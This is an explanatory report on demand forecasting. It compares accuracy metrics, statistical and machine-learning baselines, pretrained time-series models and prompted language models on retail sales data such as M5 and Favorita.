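# Demand forecasting with language models: accuracy and reliability against statistical baselines

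## What is a demand forecast, and how is its accuracy measured?

A demand forecast is an estimate of how much of a product customers will want to buy over a coming period. Retailers, wholesalers and manufacturers use these forecasts to decide what to order, what to make and how much stock to hold. Companies have made them with statistical formulas since the mid-twentieth century and, more recently, with machine-learning models trained on sales records. In the last few years, researchers and businesses have also tried large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model can use information that a formula cannot, such as a note that a rival shop is about to close. That ability is worth paying for only if it brings forecasts closer to what customers actually buy. There are several ways to measure how close a forecast is, and they can rank the same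 forecasters differently.

### Sales, demand and empty shelves

The basic demand forecast is an estimate of how many units of one item one store will sell in each coming period, such as cartons of a particular milk on each of the next 28 days. The number of periods ahead is called the horizon. Retailers also need coarser forecasts. According to *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain* (Iyer and Dabbeeru, 2026), stores order by item and day, chains plan promotions by item and week in blocks of six to twelve weeks, and supplier reviews cover 26 or 52 weeks of volume. One way to meet all of these needs is to forecast every item in every store and add up the results, which guarantees that the plans agree. Random errors on single items partly cancel in the total, but a small bias in the same direction on every item accumulates.

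Companies want to forecast demand, but they record sales, which can understate demand when an item sells out. *FreshRetailNet-50K* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a store that runs out of strawberries at 11 a.m. after selling 100 units, when customers wanted 200. A model trained on those sales forecasts about 100, so the store orders about 100 and sells out again. Statisticians call such data censored. *The Data Debt of Stockouts* (2026) explains that sales of four units mean a demand of four if stock remained, and at least four if the item sold out.

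Stockouts can make forecasts underestimate demand by enough to matter. Wang and colleagues, most of whom work for the Chinese online grocer Dingdong, released hourly sales for 50,000 store-product pairs, with every stockout marked. Fewer than 2% of products were out of stock after the 6 a.m. restocking, but 26% were by 8 p.m. The team estimated the missing demand for the sold-out hours and trained forecasting models on the adjusted sales history. This reduced a systematic underestimate of 7.37% to almost zero and improved accuracy by 2.73%. These figures rest partly on simulation, since nobody can observe what customers would have bought if a sold-out product had been available. To test the estimates, the team hid sales from hours when products were in stock and checked how well the method recovered them.

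Stockouts also cluster on the days that are hardest to forecast. In the Dingdong data, they were more common under deep discounts and in rain, when shoppers switched from outdoor markets to ordering on their phones. The public data sets that most researchers use, including those from Walmart and the Ecuadorian grocer Corporación Favorita, do not record stockouts. Published accuracy figures for "demand" are therefore nearly always based on sales, and a forecast that correctly put strawberry demand at 200 would score worse than a forecast of 100.

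A zero in the sales record can also mean that there was no demand. Many items in a single store sell nothing on most days, a pattern forecasters call intermittent demand. *Count data and intermittent demand*, a chapter of the online textbook by Stephan Kolassa, Bahman Rostami-Tabar and Enno Siemsen, gives finer time units and growing product variety as reasons it is becoming more common. An item that sells every week may sell only on some days and in very few hours. In the Chicago supermarket data that Iyer and Dabbeeru studied, between 11% and 21% of items made up 80% of unit sales, and the rest sold slowly. Each slow seller brings in little revenue, but together they can make up a good part of a company's inventory.

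### The forecasters

The seasonal naive method repeats the value from the same point in the last season, so last Wednesday's sales become the forecast for next Wednesday. It takes almost no computation, which makes it the standard baseline. Simple baselines can be hard to beat. *Low-hanging fruit*, another chapter of the same textbook, cites a study by Steve Morlidge of several businesses in which half the forecasts were no more accurate than repeating the latest value.

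Exponential smoothing keeps a running estimate and moves it part of the way towards each new observation. If the estimate is 20, sales come in at 30 and the smoothing weight is 0.1, the new estimate is 21. Fuller versions add a trend and a seasonal pattern. ARIMA, short for autoregressive integrated moving average, predicts the next value from a weighted sum of recent values and recent forecast errors, usually after taking differences between periods to remove a trend. Both are classical methods, meaning statistical models that an analyst fits to one series at a time.

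Classical methods work better for products that sell steadily than for those that sell slowly. On an intermittent series, exponential smoothing gives its highest forecast just after a sale and its lowest after a long period without one. If most sales come from a few regular customers who restock when they run out, the forecast should instead be lowest just after a sale and rise as time passes. The usual remedy, Croston's method, smooths the size of the sales and the gap between them separately, then divides the size by the gap.

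Boosted trees are many small decision trees trained in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They learn from a table of past sales, prices, dates and promotions for thousands of items, so the forecast for a slow-selling item can use patterns found in similar items. LightGBM is the usual software.

In forecasting, a foundation model is a neural network pretrained on many time series that can forecast a new one without further training. Google's TimesFM and Amazon's Chronos are well-known examples. Most use only past values, but Mistral's Timestral, released in October 2026, also accepts future inputs that the retailer already knows, such as planned prices. Classical methods, boosted trees and foundation models are all numerical models, meaning that they work with numbers and don't use a language model.

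A prompted forecast is one that a language model writes directly from the figures and text in its prompt. For example, the prompt might contain sixty days of sales and a sentence about a promotion starting on Friday, and the model replies with fourteen numbers. An agent is a language model that takes several steps before it submits a forecast, such as searching for local events, running code on the sales file or calling a foundation model, and uses the results in its answer.

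A survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, puts prompted forecasts and agents into one scheme. The system starts in a state $s_0$ that contains the forecasting question and the information available on that date. At step $k$ the language model picks an action $a_k$ from a set of permitted actions $\mathcal{A}$ and gets back a result $o_k$, which goes into the next state:

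$$s_{k+1} = u(s_k, a_k, o_k)$$

Here $u$ is the rule for updating the state. After $K$ steps, the system reads the forecast off the final state. If $K = 1$ and $\mathcal{A}$ contains only the action "emit", which submits the forecast, then no search result or earlier model output can affect the forecast, so it depends only on the prompt. A prompted forecast is thus an agent with one step and no tools. Xu and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree. They consider the number of steps an incomplete measure of it because the range of actions and how the system uses each result also matter.

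### Scoring a single number

A point forecast gives one number per period, and its error is the difference between that number and actual sales. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of these errors, ignoring whether each forecast was too high or too low. Because MAE is measured in units sold, it is misleading for comparing products with different sales volumes. An error of 15 units is small for a product that sells 2,000 but large for one that sells 30.

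Businesses often deal with this by using the mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE, which divides each error by that period's actual sales. MAPE is undefined when sales are zero and can become very large when they are small. A miss of two units counts as 200% on a day with one sale and as 2% on a day with a hundred. MAPE therefore favors forecasts that are too low. *Error measures*, the textbook's chapter on scoring, illustrates this with a fair die. The average roll is 3.5, but always forecasting 3.5 gives an expected MAPE of 71%, while always forecasting 2 gives 52%. A common alternative, the weighted MAPE (WAPE or wMAPE), divides the sum of all absolute errors by the sum of all sales, so it can handle periods with zero sales as long as total sales are above zero.

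Rob Hyndman and Anne Koehler proposed a different yardstick in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (2006). Their mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, divides the forecast's MAE by the MAE that a naive forecast would have had on the past data. With $T$ past observations, a horizon of $h$ periods, a season of $m$ periods, actual values $y_t$ and forecasts $\hat{y}_t$, the seasonal version is

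$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{h}\sum_{t=T+1}^{T+h}\left|y_t - \hat{y}_t\right|}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}\left|y_t - y_{t-m}\right|}$$

Suppose the seasonal naive forecast missed past sales by 10 units on average. A forecast of 104 misses actual sales of 112 by 8 units, so its scaled error is 8 / 10 = 0.8. The MASE is the average of these scaled errors over all test periods. Because the units cancel, an analyst can average the MASE across different products, such as milk and light bulbs.

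Like MAE, MASE has a serious weakness on slow sellers. The forecast with the lowest expected absolute error is the median of the possible outcomes, which is often zero for an intermittent item. If customers arrive at random and an item sells 0.3 units a day on average, it sells nothing on about 74% of days. A flat forecast of zero then has an expected absolute error of 0.30, while a forecast of 0.3, the correct average, has one of 0.44. Yet a shop that relied on the zero forecast would order nothing and miss about eight sales over four weeks. Iyer and Dabbeeru ran into this problem with the Walmart data, where the median forecast from TimesFM fell well below total sales, so they used the mean forecast instead.

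Squared errors avoid the problem, since the average outcome minimises them: in the same example the zero forecast has an expected squared error of 0.39 and the correct average 0.30. For this reason Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), in *The M5 Accuracy competition*, built the score for their retail forecasting contest on squares. For each series $i$ they computed a root mean squared scaled error, and they then took a weighted sum, the WRMSSE:

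$$\text{RMSSE}_i = \sqrt{\frac{E_i}{D_i}}, \qquad \text{WRMSSE} = \sum_i w_i\,\text{RMSSE}_i$$

Here $E_i$ is the forecast's mean squared error over the test days, and $D_i$ is the mean squared error that repeating the previous day's sales would have had on the past data. The weight $w_i$ reflects the series' dollar sales over the last 28 days of past data, so an error on a series with high sales raises the score more. The score covers twelve levels of aggregation, from single items in single stores up to the whole chain, and each level has equal weight. The single series for total sales therefore counts for as much as all 30,490 item-and-store series combined. A low WRMSSE can come largely from accurate forecasts of totals, so a reader who cares about shelf-level orders needs the score at that level.

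### Why scores from different papers do not line up

MASE compares a forecast's errors on the test days with a naive forecast's errors on past days. Relative MASE divides a method's MASE by seasonal naive's MASE on the same test days. For a single series, the past-data scaling cancels, so relative MASE equals the method's MAE divided by seasonal naive's MAE.

MASE and relative MASE can lead to opposite conclusions about a model. Suppose a model is off by 8 on average over the test for the same item, whose past seasonal naive error was 10. Its MASE is 0.8. If the test fell in a calm month when seasonal naive was off by only 6, the relative MASE is 1.33, and the model was less accurate than simply copying last week. If the test covered a holiday and seasonal naive was off by 16, the relative MASE is 0.5. Yohou's *Forecast Accuracy*, a documentation page for users of a forecasting software package,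 describes a MASE of 0.8 as "20% better than the seasonal naive baseline", which is correct for a relative MASE but not necessarily for an ordinary one.

Even two standard MASE figures may have different denominators. Yohou sets the season length to 1 by default, so on daily data it compares the forecast with one that repeats the previous day's sales. In a shop that is busy on Saturdays and quiet on Mondays, sales might change by an average of 20 units from one day to the next but only 10 between the same day in consecutive weeks. A forecast with an average error of 8 units would then score 0.4 with a season length of 1 and 0.8 with a season length of 7. The textbook's denominator uses forecasts one step ahead, while the numerator may use forecasts many steps ahead, so good methods can score above 1. *Error measures* cites competitive results of 1.38 on monthly data and 2.28 on yearly data.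 The chapter adds that people often compute the denominator from the test period by mistake.

Relative MASE removes some of these differences but introduces others. It depends on how well seasonal naive performs on the chosen data and on the method used to average over items. If a method halves the error on one item and doubles it on another, the ordinary average of the two ratios is 1.25, which looks like a loss, while the geometric mean is 1.0, which looks like a draw. Methods can be compared safely when they are tested on the same series and dates with the same scoring code, but not by ranking MASE values taken from different papers.

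### Scoring a range

A quantile forecast is a value that demand should stay below with a stated probability, such as 90%. A shop can use it to decide how much spare stock to hold, which it cannot do from a point forecast alone. The newsvendor rule is a standard formula for order quantities that calculates the right probability from the cost of a lost sale and the cost of a leftover unit.

The usual score for a quantile forecast is the pinball loss. For probability level $\tau$, forecast $q$ and actual sales $y$,

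$$L_\tau(q,y) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y \ge q \\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y < q \end{cases}$$

If the 90% quantile forecast is 130 and sales reach 150, the forecast is 20 too low and the pinball loss is 0.9 × 20 = 18. If sales are 110, the forecast is 20 too high and the loss is 0.1 × 20 = 2. Raising the forecast by one unit lowers the loss by 0.9 when sales exceed it and raises the loss by 0.1 when they fall short, so the average loss is lowest when sales exceed the forecast one time in ten, which is the definition of the 90% quantile. At the 50% level, the pinball loss is half the absolute error.

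Some forecasters give a whole probability distribution. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) averages the pinball loss over every level from 0 to 1 and doubles the result. For a forecast that puts all its probability on one number, CRPS equals the absolute error, so point forecasts and full distributions can be compared on the same scale. Many papers approximate CRPS with nine levels, from 10% to 90%. This leaves out the levels above 90%, which a shop needs if it wants to be in stock 98% of the time.

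An interval's coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside it. An 80% interval runs from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile, and should contain about 80 of every 100 outcomes. This agreement between stated probabilities and actual outcomes is called calibration. Coverage can fall short by chance, so testing it requires many outcomes. *Error measures* works through a case in which 90 of 100 intervals at the 95% level contain the outcome. A standard chi-squared test gives 5.26, above the threshold of 3.84 for rejecting chance as the explanation at the 5% level.

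Coverage is also easy to game. A forecaster could hit an 80% target by giving very wide ranges on four days out of five and a tiny one on the fifth. Pinball loss and CRPS penalise the wide ranges, so coverage should be reported with one of them.

### Testing from several dates

All of these scores depend on when the test starts. Svetunkov (2025) explains in *Rolling Origin* that when there is only one test period, an outlier or a sudden shift in level can make a poor model score best. Testers address this with a rolling origin. They pick a date, hide all the data after it, score the model's forecast over the horizon, then move the date forward and repeat.

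Iyer and Dabbeeru used four 28-day windows on the Walmart data and six eight-week windows on each category from the Chicago chain. They warn that so few windows give their tests little power, partly because neighbouring windows share most of their history. They count one model as beating another only when the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. By that standard, a gain of a percent or two on a single window is weak evidence.

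The forecaster may also use only information available on each starting date. Xu and colleagues use the term feature leakage for inputs that nobody could have had on that date, but it is not always clear which inputs count. Wang and colleagues, for instance, assume that discounts, holidays and weather are known for the seven days ahead. A grocer knows its own discounts and the calendar in advance, but it has only a forecast of the weather.

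## How accurate are the methods that use no language model?

Forecasters were comparing numerical models on shared data long before language models existed, so the standard a language model has to meet is well documented. Much of the evidence comes from the M competitions, public contests named after the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis. The organisers publish only the earlier part of many time series, then score entrants' forecasts of the rest.

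### What the M competitions found

The M4 competition of 2018 covered 100,000 time series. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018) reported that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations, which blend the forecasts of several models, most of them classical. The most accurate entry was a hybrid of statistical and machine-learning techniques. The University of Nicosia, Makridakis's employer, concluded in *The M competitions and their far reaching contributions* that single statistical or machine-learning methods are "of limited value".

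M5 followed in 2020 and used only retail data, from Walmart. According to Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2022), in *M5 accuracy competition*, entrants submitted forecasts for 30,490 item-store pairs, and the organisers added these up to score all 42,840 series in the hierarchy. This time the leading entries used LightGBM. The winner, with a WRMSSE of 0.520, averaged several LightGBM models, some of which forecast each future day directly while others used their own earlier forecasts as inputs.

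Most teams did far worse. The best of the organisers' simple benchmarks was exponential smoothing with automatically chosen settings, which uses only past sales. It outperformed 92.5% of all submissions, according to *Exponential smoothing*, a chapter of the textbook by Kolassa, Rostami-Tabar and Siemsen. Anyone could enter, and many entries were presumably casual, so the figure is a better measure of the field as a whole than of what experts can do with boosted trees.

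M5 also favors methods that use only past sales. Iyer and Dabbeeru tested this by changing the inputs to a trained LightGBM model so that every item appeared at its regular price with no promotions planned. The item-level error rose by only 0.006 on M5, but by 0.195 on soft drinks from the Chicago chain Dominick's and by 0.233 on a set of breakfast products. M5 uses sales from Walmart, which is known for steady low prices, so ignoring prices and promotions adds much less error there than at a chain that runs frequent deals.

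### Tuned and pretrained models on four retailers' data

Iyer and Dabbeeru published the broadest recent comparison in October 2026. They used nine data sets from four sources: M5, Favorita's daily sales in Ecuador, six product categories from Dominick's, and weekly sales of 55 breakfast items in 77 stores. The main tests used forecasts made 28 days or eight weeks ahead.

They tuned two models, LightGBM and what they call a world model. The world model is a neural network that condenses each item's recent history into a set of numbers, the item's state, and carries that state forward one period at a time under the planned prices and promotions. For both models, they changed one setting at a time and kept a change only if the improvement was larger than the random variation between training runs. The search took 1,029 runs and 4,305 hours of computing. They then scored the final models on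 later periods that the search had not used.

Neither model was reliably better than the other, but the simple average of their forecasts was better than both. Iyer and Dabbeeru evaluated the forecasts for each data set in three ways: at store level and above, at item level, and over the whole forecast window as one block. The average had a lower error than both models in 22 of these 27 cases. Across 240 paired comparisons with LightGBM alone, it was clearly more accurate in 106 and clearly less accurate in 18.

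The table gives their WRMSSE (lower is better), averaged over all levels of each hierarchy. "With plan" means the model also received future prices and promotions. The exponential smoothing column shows the best of several reconciled versions. Reconciliation means forecasting every level separately, from single items to the chain total, and then adjusting the forecasts so they add up.

| Data set | Seasonal naive | Exponential smoothing, reconciled | TimesFM, history-only | TimesFM with plan | Tuned LightGBM | Average of tuned models |
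|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analgesics | 1.374 | 0.836 | 0.804 | 0.723 | 0.702 | 0.687 |
| Bottled juice | 1.279 | 0.878 | 0.791 | 0.673 | 0.581 | 0.551 |
| Cheese | 1.187 | 0.742 | 0.727 | 0.612 | 0.532 | 0.477 |
| Frozen entrees | 0.677 | 0.549 | 0.529 | 0.476 | 0.338 | 0.332 |
| Soft drinks | 1.001 | 0.617 | 0.909 | 0.770 | 0.680 | 0.650 |
| Snack crackers | 1.399 | 0.698 | 1.079 | 0.855 | 0.778 | 0.790 |
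| Breakfast items | 1.038 | 0.693 | 0.691 | 0.482 | 0.494 | 0.469 |
| M5 | 1.146 | 0.945 | 0.964 | 0.982 | 0.697 | 0.658 |
| Favorita | 0.662 | 0.570 | 0.518 | 0.501 | 0.448 | 0.403 |

TimesFM beat seasonal naive on all nine data sets without any training on the retailer's data, but lost to tuned LightGBM on all nine when given only past sales. Part of that gap arose because TimesFM lacked the planned prices and promotions. Adding them on the breakfast items cut its error from 0.691 to 0.482, slightly below that of tuned LightGBM. On M5, where prices and promotions do little to predict sales, adding them made TimesFM slightly less accurate.

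The other foundation models were less dependable. Chronos-Bolt, a faster version of Chronos, did worse than seasonal naive on snack crackers and M5. Timestral with the plan scored 13.892 on analgesics because a few extremely high quantiles dominated the mean of its output. Iyer and Dabbeeru ran all the foundation models as published, so these scores measure the accuracy a retailer would get without adapting the models.

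Exponential smoothing did surprisingly well. On soft drinks and snack crackers it beat even the average of the tuned models, although it used no data on prices or promotions. Picking the best reconciled version after seeing the scores somewhat overstates its accuracy, but it still beat seasonal naive everywhere.

The best choice also depends on the product:

- **Promoted lines.** On items with frequent price cuts, LightGBM was clearly more accurate than the world model on six of the nine data sets and clearly less accurate on two.
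- **Slow sellers.** The two models were nearly level: the world model was ahead on five data sets and LightGBM on four. Their average beat LightGBM on all nine.
- **Items kept out of training.** Iyer and Dabbeeru withheld a fifth of the items from training on five data sets, then gave the models those items' recent sales and asked for forecasts. The world model's error rose by at most 0.040, and LightGBM's by up to 0.311. LightGBM forecast as little as 66% of actual sales on these items.

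Most of LightGBM's loss of accuracy on withheld items came from one input, the item's label, which was new to the model. Without the label, its error rose by at most 0.061, but it became less accurate on the items it had trained on. The world model was still more accurate than LightGBM on four of the five data sets. All the withheld items had a sales history, so the test did not cover new products.

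The average is a safe choice, though not always the most accurate one. On a last set of periods that Iyer and Dabbeeru kept out of the final runs, it was the most accurate of the three on only three of eight data sets, but it was never the least accurate. In a test of forecasts 52 weeks ahead, it was the most accurate on five of seven data sets.

Iyer and Dabbeeru also built ranges from each model's past errors. The average's 80% ranges contained 79% of outcomes for single items in single stores, but only 66% for store totals. At that rate, a manager who planned staffing from the store ranges would see totals fall outside them about one time in three, instead of the expected one in five.

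Their evidence is limited because six of the nine data sets come from one chain in the 1990s and none records stockouts. They also tested no language model, so the table gives a standard for comparison but doesn't show whether any language model meets it.

### Can a pretrained model match the M5 winner?

A foundation model can do much better on M5 after fine-tuning, which is further training on the sales data. *AME-TS* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from Amazon Web Services pretrained on about 3.5 million series. The model contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and uses only a few of them to process any given input. During pretraining, the team steered each series towards particular experts according to how predictable, seasonal, trending and sparse it was.

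AME-TS was not pretrained on M5. Many other foundation models were, so the paper does not compare AME-TS with them on M5. Without training on M5, AME-TS scored 0.613. After fine-tuning on past sales and the day of the week, it scored 0.506, against 0.520 for the competition winner.

The improvement came from the three item levels at the bottom of the hierarchy, where the fine-tuned model's error was 13% to 22% lower than the winner's. The winner kept its lead on some totals, such as product categories within a store, where it scored 0.480 against 0.502. The comparison is weakened because the winning team submitted its forecasts before anyone outside the contest had seen the outcomes, which have since been public for years, and because the overall gap is under 3% on a single 28-day window. The result shows that one pretrained model can match a carefully engineered set of boosted trees, but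 it is weak evidence that the model is better.

Other pretrained models have done badly on the same data. Yang, Cao and Liu (2025), in *Foundation Models for Demand Forecasting via Dual-Strategy Ensembling*, measured an overall error of 2.436 for Chronos. For single items in single stores, its error was 0.945, close to the top M5 entry's 0.884. For Walmart's total sales, its error was 3.193, compared with 0.201 for the top entry. Forecasts that were slightly too low on most items, or slightly too high on most items, would produce this pattern.

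### When averaging forecasts helps

Averaging forecasts helps most when the models err in opposite directions. Suppose a shop sells 100 units after one model forecast 110 and another forecast 94. Their average, 102, is off by 2, while the individual forecasts are off by 10 and 6. If the forecasts had both been too high, at 110 and 106, their average would have been off by 8, which is worse than the 106 forecast.

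In Iyer and Dabbeeru's recent retail tests, the world model was clearly ahead of LightGBM in 57 comparisons and clearly behind in 63, and the two did well on different data sets. Yang and colleagues averaged LightGBM with PatchTST, a neural network, and got an error of 0.499 on M5, against 0.523 for the winning entry by their measurement. Fitting the weights to past errors adds little to a plain average. When Iyer and Dabbeeru fitted weights to the error over all levels, the combination did better than with equal weights in 8 comparisons and worse in 16.

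Zanotti (2025), in *The cost of ensembling*, found that averaging models was sometimes not worth the extra computing time. He tested up to ten models on M5 and on VN1, a set of weekly sales from 46 online retailers. On M5, the best single model, a boosted-tree program called XGBoost, had an item-level error of 0.739. The best combination had an error of 0.741 and took about four times as long to compute. On VN1, averaging the two most accurate models cut the error from 1.554 to 1.478. Averaging the two fastest gave an error of 5.694, because one of them, a linear regression, had an error of 6.535. He chose the combinations with hindsight, so a business choosing in advance would probably get somewhat less accurate forecasts.

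### Slow sellers

The choice of score matters most for slow-selling items. In *The Nixtlaverse*, Sprangers, Mergenthaler Canseco and colleagues (2026) ran five untuned models on all 30,490 M5 series. They work for the forecasting company Nixtla and present the results as a demonstration of its software, not as a ranking of methods. NHITS, a neural network, had the best MASE, 0.874, but the worst WRMSSE, 1.888, and its forecasts added up to only 70% of actual sales in the final window. Automatic exponential smoothing had a MASE of 1.050 and the best WRMSSE, 0.673, and its total was within 1% of actual sales. Choosing by MASE alone would therefore have favored NHITS, even though its low forecasts would leave shelves empty.

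Croston's method scored 0.957 on WRMSSE, worse than seasonal naive's 0.847, but its average error on single items was lower. A likely reason for the difference is that Croston's forecast is flat across the week, so its totals miss the weekend peaks that dominate store and chain sales.

For stock decisions, the high quantiles matter more than the average. *Intermittent time series forecasting* (Damato, Rubattu and colleagues, 2026) compared quantile forecasts on more than 40,000 series, including M5, car parts and Royal Air Force spare parts. It tested local models, which learn from one series at a time, against global models, which learn from all the series together. The simplest baseline uses the quantiles of an item's past sales as its forecast, so if the item sold two units or fewer on 90% of past days, the 90% quantile forecast is 2.

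That baseline is hard to beat on the sparsest data. The baseline's scaled loss at the 90% quantile was 3.20 on an online shop's daily sales, and the four more advanced local models scored between 3.18 and 3.31. On M5, the best local model cut the loss from 1.54 to 1.25. A small global neural network called TiDE consistently beat the local models and used less computing time.

LightGBM did worse in Damato and colleagues' study than in the others. It was slower to train and less accurate than the small neural networks, and its scores varied widely between training runs. This doesn't contradict the M5 results, because Damato and colleagues had it forecast whole probability distributions instead of single numbers and gave it no prices or promotions. They also found that the assumed distribution of demand affects forecasts of extreme values. At the 99% quantile, TiDE did better on all five data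 sets with a Tweedie distribution, which combines a spike at zero with a long upper tail, than with the more common negative binomial. They left pretrained models for later work.

Even good models are poor at predicting whether an item will sell at all in a given period. Iyer and Dabbeeru measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability of no sales and what happened. Their models scored 0.190, worse than the 0.138 from using each item's share of zero-sale periods over the previous year as the forecast.

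### Three levels of baseline

These results give three baselines, each harder to beat than the last: seasonal naive, a well-fitted classical method, and a tuned or pretrained model. The table lists published WRMSSE scores on M5. The first two scores come from Sprangers and colleagues, who scored the last 28-day window with the competition's formula.

| Baseline | Method | WRMSSE on M5 |
|---|---|---|
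| Seasonal naive | Repeat last week | 0.847 |
| Classical | Automatic exponential smoothing | 0.673 |
| Pretrained | AME-TS, no training on M5 | 0.613 |
| Tuned | LightGBM models of the M5 winner | 0.520 |
| Pretrained and tuned | AME-TS, fine-tuned | 0.506 |
| Tuned combination | LightGBM with PatchTST | 0.499 |

Beating seasonal naive proves little because the method copies all the noise in a single past week. Suppose Wednesday sales vary randomly around a steady level with variance $\sigma^2$. A forecast that copies last Wednesday has an expected squared error of $2\sigma^2$, half from last week's noise and half from next week's. Averaging the last $n$ Wednesdays reduces the first half, so the ratio of the two typical errors is

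$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2(1+1/n)}{2\sigma^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{1+1/n}{2}}$$

With four Wednesdays, the ratio of the average's error to seasonal naive's error is 0.79. A method could therefore have an error 21% below seasonal naive while only computing a four-week average. In Iyer and Dabbeeru's table, reconciled exponential smoothing had errors 14% to 50% below seasonal naive, and tuned LightGBM had errors 32% to 55% below.

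The accuracy of a baseline depends on how it is set up. Sprangers and colleagues also ran LightGBM with default settings and a handful of inputs, and it scored 1.045, worse than repeating last week's values. Iyer and Dabbeeru's tuning cut LightGBM's error on the Favorita data from 0.922 to 0.580. A language model reported to beat LightGBM may therefore have beaten a version that no retailer would use.

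In a fair test, the numerical model also has the same information as the language model. If the language model's prompt mentions a promotion, the boosted trees should have a column for it. Otherwise the language model can look more accurate just because it had more information. Most of TimesFM's improvement on the breakfast items, for example, came from knowing the plan.

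## How accurate is a language model when it is simply prompted?

A retailer can prompt a language model for a forecast without training anything, but the forecast is worth using only if it beats the numerical baselines. In a large test from October 2026, two language models that received only past values scored close to seasonal naive and worse than every foundation model. They did much better when the prompt included information about the future. In another benchmark from the same month, language models beat the foundation models.

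### Turning sales into text

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a short chunk such as a word or part of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one and adds it to the text. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, treated a series of numbers as text of this kind, so that continuing the text amounts to forecasting. Their method, LLMTime, has four steps:

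1. Divide every value by a percentile of the history. If that percentile is 200 units, a day with 150 sales becomes 0.75 and a peak day with 380 becomes 1.90. Dividing by the maximum would leave no value above 1, so the model would have no examples of a number gaining a digit and would be less likely to forecast a new peak.
2. Write the values as digits. Drop the decimal points, put spaces between digits and commas between values. The two days above become "7 5 , 1 9 0".
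3. Let the model continue the text until it has written enough values, then undo the rescaling.
4. Repeat the third step about twenty times. The median of the twenty values for each day is the point forecast, and their spread gives quantile forecasts.

The spaces between digits make GPT-3 use one token per digit. Without them, it splits 42235630 into the tokens 422, 35 and 630, and changing one digit can change the whole split. LLaMA, Meta's family of open models, already splits numbers into digits, and the extra spaces made its forecasts worse.

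Because the model writes the digits in order, the probability of a value is the product of the probabilities of its digits. If the first digit is 7 with probability 0.4, and 5 follows 7 with probability 0.3, then 0.75 has a probability of 0.12. Gruver and colleagues spread this probability evenly over the interval from 0.75 to 0.76, which gives a density that they can compare with a statistical model's. For a value $x$ whose digit string has probability $p_k$, with $n$ digits after the decimal point in base $B$,

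$$\log p(x) = \log p_k + n \log B$$

In the example $n = 2$ and $B = 10$, so the density is 0.12 × 100 = 12. A distribution built this way can have almost any shape, which could suit slow sellers. For example, an item might sell either nothing or about twenty units, depending on whether one trade customer calls. A bell curve fitted to that history could peak near ten units, an amount the item never sells.

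Gruver and colleagues think a model trained on text can continue a sales series sensibly because it is biased towards repetition and simple rules. After 4.2, 8.6, 1.0, 4.2, 8.6, such a model is likely to predict 1.0, which is also the seasonal naive forecast. To continue a straight trend, it only has to add the same amount each time. Combining patterns is harder, and GPT-3 managed it only sometimes. This matters for demand forecasting because many products have both a weekly cycle and a trend.

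### The 2023 results and their baselines

LLMTime had the lowest or second-lowest MAE on each of three public collections of time series, without training on any of them. Larger models generally forecast better, but GPT-4 had a clearly higher (worse) CRPS than GPT-3, and the chat versions of LLaMA-2 tended to do worse than the plain versions. Gruver and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 did worse because its tokenizer could not easily produce an unbroken stream of single digits and because it was trained on human ratings, which is known to damage calibration.

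Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLMs as Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasters*, argued that the comparison had been too easy because its neural baselines were out of date. They added recent neural networks and two very simple linear models, which predict each future value as a weighted sum of past ones. They trained each linear model only on the history in the language model's prompt, so both had the same data.

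The linear models were more accurate than GPT-4o on the three data sets for which Park and colleagues give detailed scores. On exchange rates, GPT-4o had an MAE of 0.360, against 0.230 and 0.257 for the two linear models. On weather data, it had an MAE of 0.188, against 0.164 and 0.139. Training and running a linear model also took far less time than one LLMTime forecast from a small LLaMA model. To limit costs, these comparisons used only the last test window of each data set, so small differences mean little. The result also depends on the data. On the Monash archive, a broad collection of real series, GPT-4 had a slightly lower MAE than the better linear model, 0.696 against 0.707.

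A linear model fitted to one window is about as hard to beat as a well-fitted classical method. The 2023 to 2025 evidence suggests that prompted models were in the same range of accuracy as simple statistical methods, sometimes slightly ahead and often behind, and cost much more to run. Whether building a language model into a trained numerical forecaster helps is a separate dispute.

### Sensitivity to noise

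Park and colleagues traced much of the weakness to noise, the random variation in any real series. GPT-4 continued clean mathematical curves almost perfectly, but its error rose sharply when the team added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to values between 0 and 1. They suspect the cause is the way numbers are encoded as digits. The numbers 0.499 and 0.501 are nearly equal but have no digit in common after the decimal point, so a tiny change in a sales figure can greatly change the text that the model is continuing.

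The effect persisted on real series but was smaller. On the Monash archive, added random noise raised GPT-4's MAE from 0.696 to 0.733 and that of the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 from 0.721 to 1.031. Missing values raised GPT-4's MAE to 0.912. The linear model's MAE was 0.707 on clean data and stayed between 0.706 and 0.712 throughout. Gruver and colleagues had reported better results with missing values. They wrote each one as "NaN", and LLaMA-2 70B then forecast about as well as classical methods that first filled the gaps by interpolation. Which finding holds matters for retail data, where closed days and delisted items leave many gaps, but the two teams did not test the same models on the same series.

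Smoothing the history before prompting helped only sometimes. One filter cut GPT-4o's error on one data set from 0.232 to 0.200 but raised it on exchange rates from 0.360 to 0.372.

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Enhancing Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting in Off-the-Shelf LLMs via Noise Injection* that deliberately adding noise to the input improved the forecasts. Their method follows LLMTime, but before writing the values as digits it adds a random amount to each one, with a standard deviation of $\alpha$ times that of the series. If daily sales have a standard deviation of 50 units and $\alpha$ is 0.02, the typical change is about one unit. The method repeats this with different random amounts to create several prompts, then takes the median of their forecasts.

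Plain LLMTime had a lower MAE than ARIMA on seven of the eleven short series tested. With added noise, the language models beat ARIMA on all eleven, and the MAE on a series of Istanbul traffic fell by 45%. The gains also held on stock prices from May to July 2025, which could not have been in the models' training data.

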